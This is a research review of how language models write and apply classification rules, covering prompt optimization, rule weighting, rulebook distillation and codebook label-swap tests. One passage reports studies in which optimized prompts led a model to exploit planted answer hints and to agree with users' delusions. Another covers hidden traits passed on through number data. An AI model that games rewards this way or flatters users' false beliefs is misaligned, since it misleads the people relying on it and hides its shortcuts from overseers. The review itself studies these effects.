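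The policy still changed the decisions a great deal. In a test with 100 successful and 1,000 unsuccessful founders, GPT-4o-mini without a policy picked about 387 people, of whom 53 had succeeded. With the best policy it picked about 31, of whom 20 had succeeded. The demanding rules may have worked partly by making the model less likely to answer "True", regardless of what each rule required. Mu and colleagues did not compare the policy with a single sentence telling the model to approve only exceptional founders, so the effect of the individual rules is unknown.

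They also chose among candidate policies by scoring them on the training examples, so the chosen policy could fit those examples too closely. The share of picked founders who had succeeded ranged from 21 to 65% across eight test sets. In a later variant, OpenAI's stronger o3 model wrote the policy and GPT-4o-mini still applied it. This raised the average share from 17 to 41% on test sets where only 2% of founders had succeeded.

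GPT-4o-mini might also have recognized some of the founders, even though the researchers had removed their names. *VCBench* (2025) alters founders' profiles to reduce the risk of identifying them by more than 90%. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) reports that the policy method scored 34.0% on that benchmark on F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false picks. The best entry scored 36.6%. The policy's average on its original eight test sets was 31.7%, so recognition probably does not explain much of its success.

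### Judging each rule separately

When a language model receives ten rules in one prompt, nobody can see how it combines them. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with an equation instead. It first shows a language model 20 labelled examples and asks for five general rules. The model then judges each rule separately on every training case, returning +1 if the rule points to the positive class, −1 if it points to the negative class and 0 if it does not apply. *RLIE* drops any rule that applies to fewer than a fifth of the cases.

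A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then gives each remaining rule a weight. If zⱼ is the judgement on rule j, βⱼ its weight and b a constant, the probability of the positive class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ

The fitting procedure penalizes large weights and sets the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. The system then finds the 20 training cases with the largest gap between p and the correct label, gives the language model these cases and the current rules, and prompts it for better rules. It keeps at most ten rules, fits the weights again and repeats the process until three rounds bring no improvement.

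Suppose that the task is to spot fake hotel reviews and the system has learned these three invented rules, with b = −0.1:

| Rule | Weight | Judgement on one review | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extravagant praise suggests a fake | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Concrete details about the room suggest a genuine review | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Complaints about small faults suggest a genuine review | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

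The sum s is −0.1 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.2, so p is 0.55 and the system classifies the review as fake. If the review also mentioned that breakfast ended rather early, and the model counted this as a complaint, the third judgement would become −1, s would fall to −0.2, p would fall to 0.45 and the system would classify the review as genuine. The reader can trace the decision to one judgement and dispute it. The reader can also use the equation to calculate how deleting the third rule would affect every stored case, without querying a language model.

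The system sometimes learned tiny weights. For predicting which of two headlines would attract more clicks, it gave 0.039 to a rule about surprising outcomes, 0.005 to one about relatable situations and zero to one about urgency. A judgement of +1 on the first rule raises p from 50% to only 51%. If the constant is close to zero, the first rule decides every pair of headlines to which it applies, and the second matters only when the first does not apply. Someone who knew this could predict the decisions without arithmetic.

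Yang and colleagues also put the finished rules in the language model's prompt, with and without their weights. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model.

| Task | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and weights in the prompt | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 53.9% | 65.7% | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| Signs of stress in posts | 64.7% | 77.5% | 77.9% | 82.3% |
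| More popular headline | 61.2% | 66.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Highly cited papers | 62.5% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 64.6% |
| Text written by AI | 82.4% | 89.6% | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| More shared tweet | 63.5% | 64.4% | 62.5% | 65.7% |

The researchers repeated the comparison with two Qwen3 models, of 80 and 235 billion parameters, for a total of 18 comparisons. Adding the weights to the prompt lowered accuracy in 12 of them and raised it in 5. The weighted sum was more accurate than the prompt with rules and weights in 17. In another version, the prompt also included the equation's answer for each case. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored 57.3% on the citation task, although it would have scored 64.6% by always repeating the answer it was given.

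Yang and colleagues conclude that language models are good at proposing and judging rules but unreliable at weighing them. However, their experiment changes how the rules are judged as well as how they are weighed. The weighted sum uses a separate judgement for each rule, while the prompt makes the model consider all the rules together, so some of the loss may come from less careful judging rather than faulty weighing. Either way, an auditor can rely on a weight in the equation to have exactly the effect its size implies, but the executor may not follow a weight written in a prompt.

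The first column of the table shows how well the executor did without any rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 82% of AI-written and human texts correctly this way, so most of the final 91% does not depend on what the rules contain. The learned rules added at least 17 points on fake reviews and signs of stress, so their content must matter much more there.

The model's own opinions can also affect the separate judgements. In the tweet task, the model is prompted to choose which tweet will get more retweets according to a rule. If it already has a view of the answer, it could present that view as what the rule implies, especially when the rule is as loose as "prioritize clarity and immediate comprehension". *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) uses narrower questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it explicitly criticizes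 a product, and then answers them for each case. A logistic regression turns the answers into a label. The model is never asked for the label at this stage, which leaves less room for its own guess, though it still decides what counts as criticism.

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes CLIPPER, in which a language model writes a complete classifier as executable rules and a procedure taken from older rule-learning methods selects among them. On text, CLIPPER beat a conventional search for rules by a wide margin. As in the RuleChef tool of Kovács and colleagues, the rules run as code, so no model has to interpret them when a new case arrives, and anyone who runs them gets the same label. The rules are harder to write, however, because whoever writes them has to express a concept such as "deceptive" in terms that a program can check.

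### A rulebook that the final model does not read

Calling a large model for every rule and every case is slow. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning for Global and Local Interpretability*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) present eXTC, a system that learns a rulebook and then trains a small model to work without it. They tested it on three tasks: deciding whether a contract supports a statement, whether a conference accepted a paper, given its reviews, and whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

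In the first stage, GPT-5.4-mini writes rules and GPT-4.1-mini applies them one at a time. When a rule covers a case it should not, the system adds an exception. When no rule covers a case that needs one, it writes a new rule. It then searches for a small set of rules that works well on validation data. The three finished rulebooks have five, two and four rules. One hospital rule predicts that a patient will return if they leave before biopsy results arrive and have a specialist appointment soon, with an exception when nobody has confirmed a disease.

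In the second stage, the teacher model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the rulebook and a training case, then writes its reasoning and a label, with up to four attempts to get the label right. The student model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, learns to produce the reasoning and label from the successful attempts when given only the case. The teacher's prompt forbids naming any rule in the reasoning, so the student's explanations don't name the rules either.

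The third stage is reinforcement learning. The student answers each case eight times and gets a reward of +1 for each correct label and −1 for each wrong one. In the main version, it gets no reward for following the rulebook. Training concentrates on cases where some of the eight answers are right and some wrong, because the student can learn which answers to prefer only from these.

On contracts, GPT-4.1-mini's F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.743 without rules and 0.790 with the rulebook. The student scored 0.802 after the second stage and 0.849 after the third. On hospital returns, the corresponding scores were 0.517, 0.597, 0.620 and 0.652. But the small model used as the student scored 0.847 on contracts when trained on labels alone, without a rulebook. On conference papers, this version and the full eXTC system both scored 0.825. The final scores therefore give little reason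 to think that the student depends on the rules.

Zhou and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "remains faithful to those rules during exploration". Their evidence is one selected example from each of three tasks. In the hospital example, a patient with suspicious spots on the liver is waiting for biopsy results. The student predicts that the patient will not return because there is no sign of active cancer, which matches the exception in the rule. But a model could easily reach that conclusion without the rule, and three selected examples cannot show how often the student's reasoning matches the rules.

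The researchers measured the quality of the student's explanations on the whole test set. A program checked whether each sentence of an explanation followed from separate evidence about the case, such as the relevant clause of the contract, and a language model rated how well that evidence supported the conclusion. On contracts, the first score fell from 0.576 to 0.554 during reinforcement learning, and the second rose from 4.24 to 4.37 out of 5. Neither score measures whether the explanations match the rulebook, and the researchers don't report how faithfully the rulebook describes the student's decisions.

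The training records allow a rough estimate of it, with the teacher as the reader. On conference papers, the teacher failed all four attempts on about 15% of the training cases. By the end of reinforcement learning, the student got about 23% of these right, up from 8%. With only two possible labels, each of those successes is a disagreement with the teacher. On the other 85% of cases, where the teacher had found the right label, the student was wrong about 7% of the time, and these are disagreements too. Together they come to

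0.15 × 0.23 + 0.85 × 0.07 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% of cases, compared with about 7% before reinforcement learning. The same calculation for hospital returns gives about 17%, compared with 15% before. So most of the divergence seems to arise when the student first learns to work without the rulebook, and the last stage adds a little more. These estimates are generous to the rulebook, because the teacher needed only one success in four attempts. And since 78% of the patients did not return to hospital, two systems could agree on 83% of cases without having much in common.

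Zhou and colleagues expected the student to go beyond its rules, and they call the last stage "Beyond SOP" because their name for the rulebook is a standard operating procedure. They also try to update the rulebook by having a language model compare the student's correct reasoning with the teacher's mistakes on the same hard cases and write new rules to cover the difference. With these additions, GPT-4.1-mini did better on hard test cases than it did with no rules. On the hospital cases, however, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes, only rose from 44% to 51%, which is about what guessing would give.

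That test measures whether the new rules help GPT-4.1-mini find the correct label, not whether they predict what the student will do. The student is never given the rules, so if a hospital corrected one in the published rulebook, its classifier would keep making the same decisions until someone retrained it.

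## A false instruction that raised accuracy, and prompts that overfit

Several of the systems described so far improve their rules by showing a language model cases that the current rules got wrong and having it write a new version. Engineers use the same method, called prompt optimization, to improve prompts of every kind. The procedure keeps whatever text scores well, whether or not it is true.

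### Rewriting a prompt from written feedback

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, studied a common form of the procedure. A model first answers a few training questions using its current prompt, and an evaluation compares each answer with the correct one. A language model then writes advice on how the answers should change, then advice on how to change the prompt to produce such answers, and finally rewrites the prompt. In their experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed, did all of this.

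The name "textual gradients" comes from the training of neural networks, where a program calculates how the error L changes with each parameter θ and takes a small step that reduces it:

θ′ = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ

In the textual version, θ is the prompt, the written advice stands in for the derivative ∂L/∂θ, and rewriting the prompt for the subtraction. There is no equivalent of the step size α, so a single rewrite can replace most of the prompt. Many versions add a validation step, in which the model writes several new prompts, tries them on separate questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current prompt.

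If the analogy held, wrong training answers would produce bad prompts, and long training on a few examples would produce prompts that work only on those examples. Melcer and colleagues tested both predictions and traced where the instructions in one unusually successful prompt came from.

### How the false instruction arose

The prompt was for Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles in which people make claims about who is lying. Each puzzle asks whether three of these people tell the truth. The answer for each person is usually yes or no, but it is "unknown" when the clues don't settle the matter. The prompt nevertheless told the model that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" and that any temptation to answer "unknown" was a sign that it should dig deeper.

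In this run, another call to the language model acted as a critic and scored each solution from 0 to 100 without seeing the correct answer. The correct answers served only to improve the critic's prompt. In one batch, the model answered "unknown" to everything. On a puzzle about Raymond, Murphy and Sima, the critic wrote that all three told the truth and gave the solution a score of zero. The solution was wrong, but the critic's answer was also wrong, because the clues left one person's truthfulness undetermined.

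The advice written from these evaluations correctly noted that the model gave up too easily. It also stated that the puzzles were designed to have definitive answers, and the next prompt included this claim, labeled "IMPORTANT". Two rewrites later, the label had become "CRITICAL", "designed" had become "ALWAYS designed", and another section claimed that the people in the question always have a determinable status.

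Melcer and colleagues removed each of the finished prompt's eight sections in turn, and also tried each section alone, to find out which part mattered. They ran every version five times on the test puzzles. The third section, which contains the "CRITICAL" claim, was the one that affected accuracy.

The claim helps because the model says "unknown" too often and is usually wrong when it does. Let w be the share of puzzles on which it wrongly gives up, r the chance that it would find the right answer if it continued, and c the share on which "unknown" is correct and the model says so. A complete ban on "unknown" changes accuracy by

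r × w − c

With invented figures of w = 40%, r = 50% and c = 5%, the ban raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. On puzzles with more undetermined people, where w and c might both be 20%, it lowers accuracy by 10 points. The instruction raises the score by ruling out an answer that is rare in the data, which Melcer and colleagues call "prevalence hacking".

When the optimizer received the correct answers directly, its advice had to allow for puzzles where "unknown" was right. The resulting prompts typically told the executor to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". This advice was better, but the executor often followed it only partly, gave up early and scored lower. The false claim therefore seems to have compensated for a weakness in the executor, much as extra reminders to check its sums did for Llama-3.1 in Xiao and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

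The evidence is weaker for the false sentence than for the third section as a whole, because the experiment removed the entire section, including sound advice such as assuming that a person lies and following the consequences. The prompts with softer wording came from other runs and also differed in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model. A newer one might give up less often, which would shrink the benefit, but no one seems to have repeated the study on newer models.

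A reader who took the false instruction literally would expect the model to rarely answer "unknown", and would probably be right. The instruction can therefore have high fidelity and affect the model's decisions while misdescribing the puzzles. Someone who judged the prompt only by its test score would keep the instruction, even though a person who knows the puzzles could spot the error at once.

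### Training on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues then deliberately gave the optimizer wrong answers. They used random answers for Web of Lies, the next option along for multiple-choice science questions, and numbers off by up to ten for arithmetic problems. The wrong answers did not significantly lower accuracy on the test questions in any of the 12 comparisons, four per task. Leaving the answers out did lower accuracy on Web of Lies when the optimizer worked without validation.

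The tests could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. The comparisons without validation used 30 runs of each kind and had a 79% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations of the variation between runs). The comparisons with validation used five runs of each kind and had only a 12% chance. If wrong labels caused a large loss in all four comparisons on a task, at least one test would have detected it 96% of the time. The results make a collapse in accuracy unlikely, but they don't show that correct labels are useless.

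Melcer and colleagues think that the optimizer mostly learns general advice from the examples, such as to reason step by step, to be concise or to avoid answering "unknown". Even a random answer can show it that "unknown" three times was not the expected answer. In another test, the model received only a request to improve the prompt, with no examples. This raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic, but not on Web of Lies.

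Given these results, if a classifier improves after a model reads labelled examples and rewrites the classifier's rules, the improvement doesn't show that the labels support the new rules. The model might have written much the same text from other labels, or from none.

### Why two studies disagree about overfitting

A classifier overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new cases. Melcer and colleagues tested for this by training on the same 30 questions for 100 steps, ten times as long as in their main experiments, with five runs for each task. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first, and they found no sign of overfitting. When the training answers were wrong, the resulting prompts did not reproduce them.

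Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *TextReg* that prompts do overfit, after only 12 optimization steps. They optimized prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. In one type of puzzle, the model works out the order of the objects from clues. In the other, people swap objects and the model tracks who ends up with what. The researchers also tested whether prompts optimized on one set of school arithmetic problems worked on two others.

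They blame prompts that grow longer while their instructions grow narrower. For a counting task, a broad instruction would be to list every item before giving the total, and a narrow one would be to count tomatoes as vegetables. They define the inefficiency of a prompt p as

I(p) = (length of p in tokens) × (1 − average scope of its instructions)

A token is a word or part of a word. The scope of an instruction is its average relevance, from 0 to 1, over all the inputs the prompt should handle. A prompt of 100 tokens with an average scope of 0.9 scores 10, while one of 300 tokens with an average scope of 0.5 scores 150. Fu and colleagues never calculate this score because they have no direct way to measure scope. They instead have a language model judge whether each rewrite narrows the instructions.

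Their method, TextReg, discards advice that seems to concern only one case. If a rewrite makes the prompt more than 20% longer or appears to narrow its instructions, TextReg requests a more compact or general version. The table compares TextReg with two earlier optimizers, TextGrad and REVOLVE. The accuracies are averages over the ordering and swapping puzzles.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Three objects | Seven objects |
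|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 41 | 87.8% | 42.0% |
| TextGrad | 351 | 91.0% | 39.8% |
| REVOLVE | 131 | 88.9% | 43.9% |
| TextReg | 160 | 88.8% | 47.0% |

The prompts were tested on small models. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was given the three-object puzzles, and Qwen2 with 7 billion and Llama 3 with 8 billion were given the seven-object ones, so scores are directly comparable only within a column. TextGrad's prompt scored highest on new puzzles like those it was trained on and lowest on the harder ones.

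This probably explains much of the disagreement. Melcer and colleagues tested their prompts on the same kind of questions they trained on, where TextGrad's prompt also looks fine. The ban on "unknown" would also pass any test drawn from the same mixture of puzzles, but it could fail on a mixture with more undetermined people.

The studies also differ in whether the same model wrote and applied the prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did both, whereas Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o write prompts using results from Qwen2.5 and then tested them mostly on other models. Some of the losses may therefore come from the change of model. The differences between methods shrank when a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, applied the prompts. On the seven-object ordering puzzles, TextReg's prompts scored 88.0%, TextGrad's 85.8% and REVOLVE's 85.3%.

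Optimization did not always hurt on the shifted tasks. Across four small models and six tasks, TextGrad's prompts did worse than a plain instruction to think step by step in 14 of 24 comparisons, better in 7 and the same in 3. Length alone cannot explain the losses, since REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's but did worse on the seven-object puzzles. The narrowness of the instructions may well explain the losses, but confirming this would require a measurement of scope.

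### Memorized answers that had no effect

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is risky to infer overfitting from how a prompt looks. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to rewrite the prompts of a research system that ran on GPT-5.4. The system searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. It scores between 0 and 1 for citation quality, or 0 if its answer is wrong.

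The optimizer trained on 24 questions and chose the best prompt using another 24 for validation. The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation questions, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test questions about entirely different topics, less than half the gain. Nearly half of the words in the winning prompt were answers copied from the training questions, which would seem to explain the smaller gain.

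But the copied answers did not raise the score, even on the questions they answered. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection. With only 24 questions and an unreliable judge, the highest-scoring prompt usually owes its score partly to luck. They also wrote a short set of instructions by hand, based on the useful part of the optimized prompt, and it achieved most of the same improvement.

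So half of a prompt can be readable and have no effect on the score. Fu and colleagues suspect that narrow text does harm, but here it did none, perhaps because GPT-5.4 is better than a small model at ignoring irrelevant lines. The researchers could not have told whether the text was harmful just by reading it, so they had to test the prompt on the memorized questions.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in thousands of rewrites by three optimizers, using five models that included GPT-5.2. They tested 60 combinations of edit type and task type, and two associations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both involved tasks that a model solves step by step, such as joining the last letters of several words. Adding redundant information was associated with a loss of about 6 percentage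 points, and adding instructions to monitor one's own reasoning with a gain of about 6. On commonsense questions, redundant information was associated with a small gain, but this was not significant after the correction. The edits were not assigned at random, so other differences between the prompts could explain the associations. The results give little support to a general rule that cluttered prompts do worse.

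A prompt can also fit one executor too closely. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved optimized prompts between models and tested them on 559 chess puzzles. The prompt optimized for Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models. The one optimized for Flash Lite brought the largest improvement on its own model but made five of the others worse. So an organization's old rules may stop working when it changes its executor, even if the task stays the same.

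### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Statistical theory can limit how much worse a prompt will do on new cases than on its training examples. The idea is to fix in advance a probability P(h) for every possible prompt h, for instance the probability that a language model would write it. In a standard form of the result, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on m examples + √( (−log P(h) + log(m/δ)) / (2m) )

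The second term penalizes prompts according to how surprising they are. A search through millions of strange texts will turn up some that fit the examples by luck, so an unusual prompt needs more evidence than a common phrase does.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied a related formula to prompts for detecting hate speech, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and at most 160 examples for each prompt. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best guarantee. With 90% confidence, its error on new comments would be below 46.8%, and the actual error was 11.2%. A much longer prompt, which covered hatred or prejudice towards specific groups and the intent to cause harm, had an actual error of 14.1%, not clearly different given the uncertainty. But the formula gave it a limit of 163%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

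As Madras and colleagues acknowledge, a limit of 46.8% is too loose to be very useful, though many such limits for language models exceed 100%. The guarantee also covers only new cases drawn from the same source as the examples, so it would not apply to the harder puzzles of Fu and colleagues. A false instruction could also meet it as easily as a true one.

A rule can also get a strong guarantee of accuracy while explaining almost nothing to an auditor. "Is this hate speech?" gets the best guarantee because it is short and predictable, but it does not define hate speech, so the model's label prior has to decide every borderline comment. The longer prompt gives an auditor much more to inspect and object to, but the formula penalizes its length and unusual wording.

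### Cues that the rule-writer can see

When a shortcut is visible in the examples and raises the score, optimizers often write it down plainly. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave half of a set of multiple-choice questions a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint was an answer field in the question's metadata. On the questions with hints, the model was rewarded for giving the hinted answer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the prompts, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model applied them.

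The prompts that led Qwen3 to exploit the hints often described the trick in detail, as did the prompts in two other settings, one of which rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. When another language model deleted the lines describing these tricks, Qwen3 exploited the rewards less and did better by the standard the researchers cared about. This is evidence that the lines had governed its behaviour.

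However, the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had asked the optimizer to look for exploits in most runs, and the model that deleted the lines knew which exploit to remove. In a smaller check without that request, the prompts were still more revealing than the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Prompts that led to little exploitation seldom mentioned it, so a shortcut that affects only a few decisions could be harder to find by reading the prompt.

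### Traits that no single example shows

Some data contains patterns that a reader can't see, even if the reader is a language model writing a rule from the data. In subliminal learning, a model with a trait, such as a love of cats, generates seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Another model trained on that data can pick up the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested whether optimizers could put such a trait into words.

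They told Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and had it continue 10,000 number sequences for each animal. Each optimizer then searched for a prompt under which the same model would be likely to produce those numbers. In principle, the original prompt is the best answer. If s* is the original prompt and s is a candidate, the expected prediction error is

a constant + the average over questions x of D( P(numbers | x, s*) ‖ P(numbers | x, s) )

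D, again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reaches its minimum of zero when s is s*, so no candidate can do better.

One of the optimizers, OPRO, works much like the rule-writers in earlier sections. In each round here, it gave GPT-5.4-mini a few examples and the best prompts so far, and the model wrote new ones. The researchers also tested their own method, SALVE, and LARGO, the earlier method it builds on. Both first train a prompt made of vectors instead of words. They then insert it where the system prompt would go and ask the model to repeat its system prompt in plain language. SALVE then builds a text prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

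| Method | Names the hidden animal | Names a visible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO with GPT-5.4-mini | 0 of 20 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| LARGO | 17 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| SALVE | 18 of 20 | 5 of 5 |

For the visible pattern, the researchers told the model to use only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. OPRO found this rule every time. On the cat data, OPRO's best prompt told the model to be "a strict numeric puzzle solver" and to keep the user's punctuation. This sensibly describes the lists, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with it.

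On the hidden-animal data, the original prompts had an average prediction error of 0.410, an empty prompt 0.523 and OPRO's prompts 0.551. The scoring did not cause OPRO's poor result, since a prompt about loving the right animal would easily have scored best. GPT-5.4-mini made 400 proposals in each run, but its final answer never named an animal. The data were lists of three-digit numbers, with nothing in them to suggest an animal such as an owl.

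SALVE and LARGO can find the trait because they use the model's internal calculations, which someone who can only send it text can't access. Their descriptions also need checking, since LARGO's best prompt for the owl data fluently praised the beauty and elegance of cats. Hu and colleagues studied only data in which they had planted a trait, and their main test involved generating numbers, not classifying cases.

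Still, the results suggest that a reader can hope to catch spurious cues that are visible in the examples or the feedback, such as a phone number in a spam message, a planted hint or an answer that is almost never correct. A rule-writer can name these cues, although it may present one as something else, as when the rarity of "unknown" became a claim about how the puzzles were designed. A reader who knows the subject can then object to the sentence, and removing it shows whether it mattered. *UNMASK* (2026) also relies on a language model to notice surface patterns, but it pairs each one with a test that a program can run.

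The written rule will probably omit a slight statistical bias spread over thousands of examples, because the rule-writer doesn't detect it. The bias can still affect decisions if the executor was trained on the same data or already reacts to the cue for other reasons. The executor can then behave like the spam filter that blocks phone numbers under a rule about deceptive offers, and improving the rule or reading it more carefully won't reveal the fault.

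## Codebooks with their definitions swapped

Changing the text of the rules can expose such an executor. Some of the most careful tests of this kind come from political science. Researchers there have long paid people to turn news reports into data by following a codebook, and now they often give the codebook to a language model instead.

The wording of a codebook matters because different projects use the same word for different things. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another coding scheme, CAMEO, does not. A model that relied on its label prior, its general idea of a protest, would give the same answers under both codebooks. It might still score well against both sets of human labels, because most protests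 fit both definitions.

### One report, two possible answers

The swap test makes the name and the definition point to different answers. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a news report about Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who staged a 24-hour hunger strike in prison against abuses by the security forces. The paper's codebook has 15 categories for what one party does to another, and this report belongs under PROTEST. In the swapped codebook, the definition of a protest appears unchanged under the name MOBILIZE, which normally covers military or police moves short of force. An executor that follows the text should therefore answer MOBILIZE. If it answers PROTEST, it has relied on the name's usual meaning instead of the definition the codebook now gives it.

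In a full swap, every definition gets a different name, so an answer can match the new name of the definition that applies, its original name or neither. These outcomes need separate counts, because a low score under the new names could mean that the executor kept using the original names or that the swap led it to give answers that match neither.

Early swap tests suggested that only large models, and not all of them, respond much to the definitions. Fonseca and Cohen (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, had models sort sentences from chemistry papers into categories such as background and conclusion, and sentences from company reports by the kind of capital they described. With every definition swapped, Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters matched the original labels about as often as with the correct definitions. Llama 2 with 70 billion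 parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched them less often, so the swap had changed some of their answers. Falcon behaved like the small models despite having 180 billion parameters.

How often GPT-3.5 followed the definitions also depended heavily on which names were swapped. About 90% of its answers followed the definition of natural capital when it was labeled "manufactured", but only about 2% followed the definition of financial capital when it was labeled "human".

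Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tried every possible way of matching definitions to label names on four datasets. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random answers. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and averaged 0.74 with swapped ones. On posts about mental health, its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, barely changed on the first task but fell from 0.32 to 0.11 on the second.

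Mohammadi and colleagues take these drops in score as a sign that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. But if the scores measure agreement with the datasets' own labels, as the paper's description implies, a model that followed every swapped definition would score around zero or below. GPT-4's score of 0.74 would then mean that it mostly kept to the usual meanings of the names.

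### Ten rearrangements of three codebooks

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) counted the outcomes separately. They used three datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. For each dataset, they rearranged the names in ten ways and had Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, classify 1,000 documents under each arrangement. The table shows the average share of each kind of answer.

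| Dataset | Agrees with the definition | Agrees with the original label | Agrees with neither | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Mistral agreed with the original labels more often than with the new definitions on all three datasets, but the reasons may differ. With the correct codebook, its weighted F1, an average over the categories that gives common ones more weight, was about 0.64 on the protest reports and 0.55 on the Pakistan reports. These scores are not directly comparable with the percentages in the table. Still, after the swap, its agreement with the original labels was 56% on the protest reports, which suggests that the swap made little difference there, and 21% on the Pakistan reports, which suggests that it changed many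 decisions. Most of those changes did not match the new definitions.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on 200 documents with one rearrangement, and it did somewhat better on two of the datasets. Its answers matched the definition on 24.5% of both the protest and the Pakistan reports, and the original label on 57% and 45% respectively. On the manifestos, which have 49 categories, its answers never matched the definition. Results from a single rearrangement are uncertain, since Mistral's adherence on the Pakistan reports varied considerably between rearrangements.

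After further training on labelled documents, the models followed the original label names more often when the definitions were swapped. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on each dataset's human labels and then repeated the swaps. Agreement with the original labels rose by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points across all six combinations of model and dataset. Agreement with the swapped definitions fell by 3 to 4 points on the protest reports, rose by 2 points for Llama on the manifestos, and did not clearly change in the other three cases. Performance with the ordinary codebook improved in all six.

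This probably happens because the codebook never changes during training. In Halterman and Keith's version, each training example consists of the codebook, a document and the correct label. Since the codebook is always the same, the model can reduce its errors by learning which documents go with which labels, without using the codebook. Their training raised Mistral's weighted F1 on the Pakistan reports from 0.53 to 0.82, but this gain alone does not show that Mistral learned the codebook. In Mishra and colleagues' test with swapped definitions on the same dataset, training raised Mistral's agreement with the original labels by 29 points and left its agreement with the swapped definitions unchanged. Training under contradictory policies, so that the same text needs different labels under different rules, would block this shortcut.

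### Labelled examples against written definitions

Many classifiers also put labelled examples in the prompt. For each new document, the system finds the most similar documents that people have already labelled and shows them to the model. With 20 such examples beside the codebook, Mistral's weighted F1 on the Pakistan reports used for development rose from 0.545 to 0.794.

To see how much of this gain required a language model, Mishra and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour vote, which simply assigns the most common label among the same 20 examples. The vote uses no codebook, yet it scored 0.765. Its share of the gain was

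(0.765 − 0.545) / (0.794 − 0.545) ≈ 0.88

or 88%. On the Pakistan reports and the manifestos, the vote recovered between 74 and 93% of Mistral's gain. On the protest reports, the examples helped too little for the ratio to mean much. When all the retrieved examples had the same label, the vote was at least as accurate as the language models. The models did better on documents whose neighbours disagreed.

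When the prompt already included the examples, the codebook contributed little to accuracy. On the Pakistan test documents, Mistral scored 0.778 with the examples alone and 0.774 with the codebook added. On the protest reports, adding the codebook lowered the larger Llama's score from 0.685 to 0.639.

To test which source the model follows when the two conflict, Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels on the retrieved examples without changing their texts. In the Pakistan data, for instance, they labeled examples of assassination "terrorism" and examples of terrorism "assassination". The table shows how often a document that the model had placed in one of the two categories moved to the other.

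| Dataset | Mistral 7B, examples only | Mistral 7B, with codebook | Llama 70B, examples only | Llama 70B, with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |
| Party manifestos | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |

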